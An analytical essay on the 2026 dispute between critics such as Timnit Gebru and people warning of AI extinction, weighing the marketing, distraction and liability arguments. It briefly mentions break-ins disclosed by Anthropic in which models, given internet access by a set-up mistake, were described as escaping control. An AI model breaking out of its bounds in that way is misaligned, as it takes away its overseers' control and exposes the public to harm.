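Gebru made the marketing charge in most detail to Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*. She said the executives' "coded message" is that AI will bring utopia if the good guys control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI when climate change was the existential risk. By her account, he answered that climate change would not kill every human but AI could. She saw the warnings of 2026 as the same story with more money behind it, because OpenAI and Anthropic were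 planning to sell shares to the public and wanted defence contracts.

Her comparison with a collapsed bridge is about responsibility. When a bridge collapses, nobody says it escaped human control. Investigators ask who designed it, inspected it and opened it to traffic. Calling a model "rogue" shifts blame from the company to the machine. The headline of her October interview with The Paper (澎湃新闻, 2026), a Shanghai news site, warned against letting "models out of control" become an excuse for companies.

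The comparison fits the break-ins Anthropic disclosed that summer well, because a headline about escaping AI leaves out the set-up mistake that had given the models internet access.

But many people who fear extinction could use the same comparison. If an engineer warns that a bridge may fall and the builders open it anyway, the warning makes their position worse. Courts generally treat a danger that the maker knew about more severely than one nobody could have foreseen. Axios used a similar image, of Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. David Krueger, an AI researcher who fears losing control of the technology, blames the builders as firmly as Gebru does. He told Democracy Now! that the break-ins were what people should expect from "the way that we're building AI".

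The bridge comparison is also hard to reconcile with another of her arguments. She told Duran that when reporters ask how she knows that "magical machine gods" do not exist, she replies that she is the wrong person to ask, meaning that those who make an extraordinary claim should have to prove it. That rule is fair for advertising, but a bridge's builder has to show that it will stand before anyone crosses it. Applied to superintelligence, the engineering rule would require companies to show that it is safe, and would not require their critics to prove that it is deadly.

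### Does the marketing charge fit people who resign?

Bender had made the same charge in May, four months before Coxon's post. In a BBC article quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she called the companies' warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". The summer's break-ins and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November have since made the claims of power much harder to call unsubstantiated, though they don't show that AI will kill everyone.

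Whether the warnings are marketing depends on who gives them. Coxon left a company weeks before a stock market listing that Axios said could value it at $2 trillion, and told the public that the company was behaving recklessly. That is unlikely to have been an attempt to promote its shares, even if he kept some. Hubinger's case is less clear because he stayed. Axios reported that many people took his statement as either a terrible public relations blunder or calculated "fear marketing". It noted that Hinton, Musk and Anthropic's own chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been giving similar odds for some time, so nobody had invented the figure for the listing. A sincere belief can still be useful to an employer, but a safety chief who says that his company has no plan for controlling its future product gives investors a reason to hesitate.

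The charge applies least to people who want nobody to build superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose institute has no AI system to sell, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The "anyone" in the title includes the good guys, which contradicts the coded message Gebru describes. Senator Bernie Sanders, who proposed a ban on superintelligence, has nothing to gain from advertising it either.

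It fits executives better. In the days after Coxon's post, Musk, Amodei and Sam Altman all called for AI development to slow down, while their companies went on developing it. A general slowdown would hold back each of their companies but also its rivals, and proposing one makes an executive look responsible whether or not it happens. Their motives may well be mixed, since Altman wrote about the danger in 2015, before OpenAI had a product.

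Gebru's version of the charge also has the weakness that no company's decision about listing its shares could count against it. She told Duran that the companies had turned up the rhetoric ahead of their listings, and then that they were using it "as an excuse not to IPO". Her account treats the same words as marketing when a company lists and as an excuse when it doesn't.

### Three critics with different reasons

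Intercept columnist Natasha Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of extinction is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms, whether or not the executives are sincere. She thinks people could waste a lot of time guessing what billionaires believe. She finds the timing suspicious because the executives spoke up just as Americans of both parties were turning against data centres and New York was restricting AI in classrooms.

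This is a stronger argument than the marketing charge because it can hold even if the warnings were sincere. It still needs evidence that the change of subject worked. Lennard thinks hostility to data centres made the executives want to talk about something else, while Lichtenberg thinks it is why people listened to Coxon. If Lennard is right about the effect, opposition to data centres should have weakened after September. Duran believed in November that voters in the midterm elections had just dealt Silicon Valley "a crushing blow". That does not suggest a distracted public, though he is a declared opponent of the industry and an election is about many things. Lennard also concedes that AI shares had fallen during the panic, so fear did not attract investors, at least in the short run.

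Ball objects to the framing. In his view, the industry has taught the public to see its leaders as geniuses whose creations no one else can understand, and the creations seem so dangerous because their makers are seen as such geniuses. He writes that the real counter-argument "is not about the numbers or probabilities", which gives little help to a reader who wants to know whether Hubinger's 10 percent is too high. A subheading in his article calls extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself", but the industry took the story over from Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and Yudkowsky, whom Ball mentions among its earlier sources and who were not AI executives.

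Gary Marcus, the psychologist who testified beside Altman in 2023, bases the distraction argument on his doubts about the technology. He has argued for years that language models are unreliable and that making them larger will not produce general intelligence. He also signed the pause letter, so he does not dismiss AI as too weak to need restraining. His doubts would lose much of their force if the systems became reliable, but Lennard's argument would not, because a perfectly reliable weapon or a very efficient data centre could still do the harm she has in mind.

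### The harms named in 2023 and in 2026

Kelsey Piper, a journalist who has written about AI risk for years, replied that the list of "real" harms has changed since the dispute began. The table lists the harms that critics of extinction talk prioritized at different times.

| Critic and date | Harms put first |
|---|---|
| Bender, March 2023 | Concentrated power, prejudice, damage to nature and to public information |
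| Margaret Mitchell, May 2023 | Discrimination, hate speech, non-consensual pornography |
| Bender, May 2026 | Environmental destruction, exploited labour |
| Gebru, August 2026 | Prejudice in training data |
| Lennard, September 2026 | Data centres, AI in war |
| Gebru, November 2026 | Data centres, concentrated power |

Piper is partly right. Weapons have moved up the list, and discrimination is less prominent than it was. But environmental damage and exploited labour were there from the start, and Gebru has hardly changed her subject. A list can also change for an honest reason, such as a change in the technology. In 2021, few people could have complained about the use of language models in war. This also counts against a firm line between real and speculative harms, since some harms now called real were speculative a few years ago.

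Neither field can claim to have discovered the problem of autonomous weapons. The British roboticist Noel Sharkey warned about them in newspapers in 2007, and human rights groups started a campaign for a ban in 2013. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute released an open letter against them signed by thousands of researchers. Meredith Whittaker organised Google employees against the company's drone contract in 2018. The Stochastic Parrots paper did not include weapons among its main warnings.

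Alex Turner's career is a second argument against the critics. Turner, an AI safety researcher known for mathematical work on why goal-seeking systems tend to acquire power, says he left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons, though he still ranks extinction as the greater danger. His case cannot show how a whole movement behaves, but it shows that someone can put extinction first and still give up a job over a nearer harm. Hinton had told Rolling Stone in 2023 that the two were compatible, but the critics could reply that he had never acted on that view, an objection that does not apply to Turner.

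Piper also argues that AI which improves itself would make the present harms worse. If machines speed up AI research, companies will want more data centres sooner, armies will get more capable weapons, and regulators will have less time to respond to either. Someone who cares only about those harms would then have a reason to support slowing self-improvement. The argument is good for energy and weapons but weaker for a job applicant rejected by a crude scoring program, because slowing the most advanced laboratories would not change that program.

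### Who was first matters less

The critics of 2026 said little about having been first. In 2023 they had complained that powerful men had only just spoken up, but in 2026 Gebru, Ball and Lennard complained that such men had been saying the same thing for years. Gebru cited Musk's remark and an open letter from 2015, and Ball cited Bostrom's 2014 book. This account is more accurate than the Rolling Stone feature, which portrayed the men as latecomers, but it undercuts part of the earlier complaint. If the extinction warnings are that old, the people who made them were not taking over a warning that Gebru gave in 2021.

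The claim has not disappeared, as Duran still introduced the Stochastic Parrots paper as the work that had exposed what chatbots are. But it is now used as a reason to trust Gebru's judgement about the present. Leike and Sharma, who both belong to the extinction side, arguably had the best grounds for complaining about credit in September, because they had given much the same warning as Coxon to a much smaller audience.

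### Liability and outside testing

On 23 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI company Hugging Face briefed the United Nations Security Council on the risks of AI. Six days later, Musk, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives joined President Trump at the White House to sign voluntary safety standards. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) opens with the ceremony. Gebru told Democracy Now! that the industry was lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody could hold it "liable through existing laws".

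The White House agreement fits that description closely, because men who had spent weeks warning of catastrophe signed standards that no one can enforce. The agreement fits "regulatory capture" less well, because capture normally means shaping binding rules, such as a licence that small competitors cannot afford. Companies may want unenforceable standards or binding rules that favour them, but showing each aim requires different evidence.

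Companies can also get weak rules without talking about extinction. The journalist Karen Hao said on Democracy Now! that when senators asked Altman about jobs, copyright and the environment in 2023, he answered by pointing to rogue AI, and they all turned to regulating the future. She exaggerates their response, since the chairman of that hearing was mainly concerned with present harms and lost jobs. Under Trump, Altman still sought lenient treatment but gave a different reason. Hao said he asked for a "light-touch approach" so that America could beat China.

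Both camps can support liability. Gebru wants courts to apply existing laws, and campaigners worried about extinction from AI have backed bills that would give developers a duty of care, including the one California's governor vetoed in 2024. But liability works much better for some harms than for others. A rejected job applicant can sue, unless the government has weakened the rule she relies on, as Trump has tried to do with disparate impact. A company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit will not make it careful enough, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue. People who fear the worst outcomes therefore want checks before a system is built or released.

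Outside testing could serve both purposes. The people who audited face recognition and the people who now test models for dangerous abilities agree that a company should not assess its own systems. They would still have to agree on what to test for. An examiner checking whether a model helps people make biological weapons will not notice that it gives Black applicants lower scores unless asked to check for that too. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development, according to Lichtenberg. Their letter and Gebru's call for liability came separately, and each camp still mostly argues for its own concerns.

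### Gebru's award

The day after the White House ceremony, a foundation in Stockholm gave Gebru the Right Livelihood Award, which journalists often call the alternative Nobel. She was one of four winners chosen from 200 nominations. The others were a Pakistani lawyer, a Georgian legal rights group and a network of women farmers in southern Africa, according to Associated Press' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026). The foundation's director said the winners were rewriting rules that "Silicon Valley's most powerful men" had assumed were theirs to write.

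The award makes it very hard to say that Gebru has been erased. She also had the memoir, two appearances on Democracy Now! within seven weeks, interviews with WIRED and a large Chinese news site, and a place in Scientific American's series on 28 scientists that June. Journalists sought her out to hear the other side during a panic about extinction.

She did not get Coxon's audience, and no chief executive had to answer her at the Security Council. It is therefore still reasonable to complain that she gets too little attention compared with people who warn of extinction, though not that people have forgotten her. According to Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026), she received the prize "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" and for pioneering technology rooted in justice and human agency. The prize was not for being the first to warn about AI harms.

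The foundation scheduled the presentation for 1 December at a Stockholm theatre. Right Livelihood's *2026 Award Presentation* (2026) advertised the evening with the line "Power wrote the story. They chose to rewrite it."
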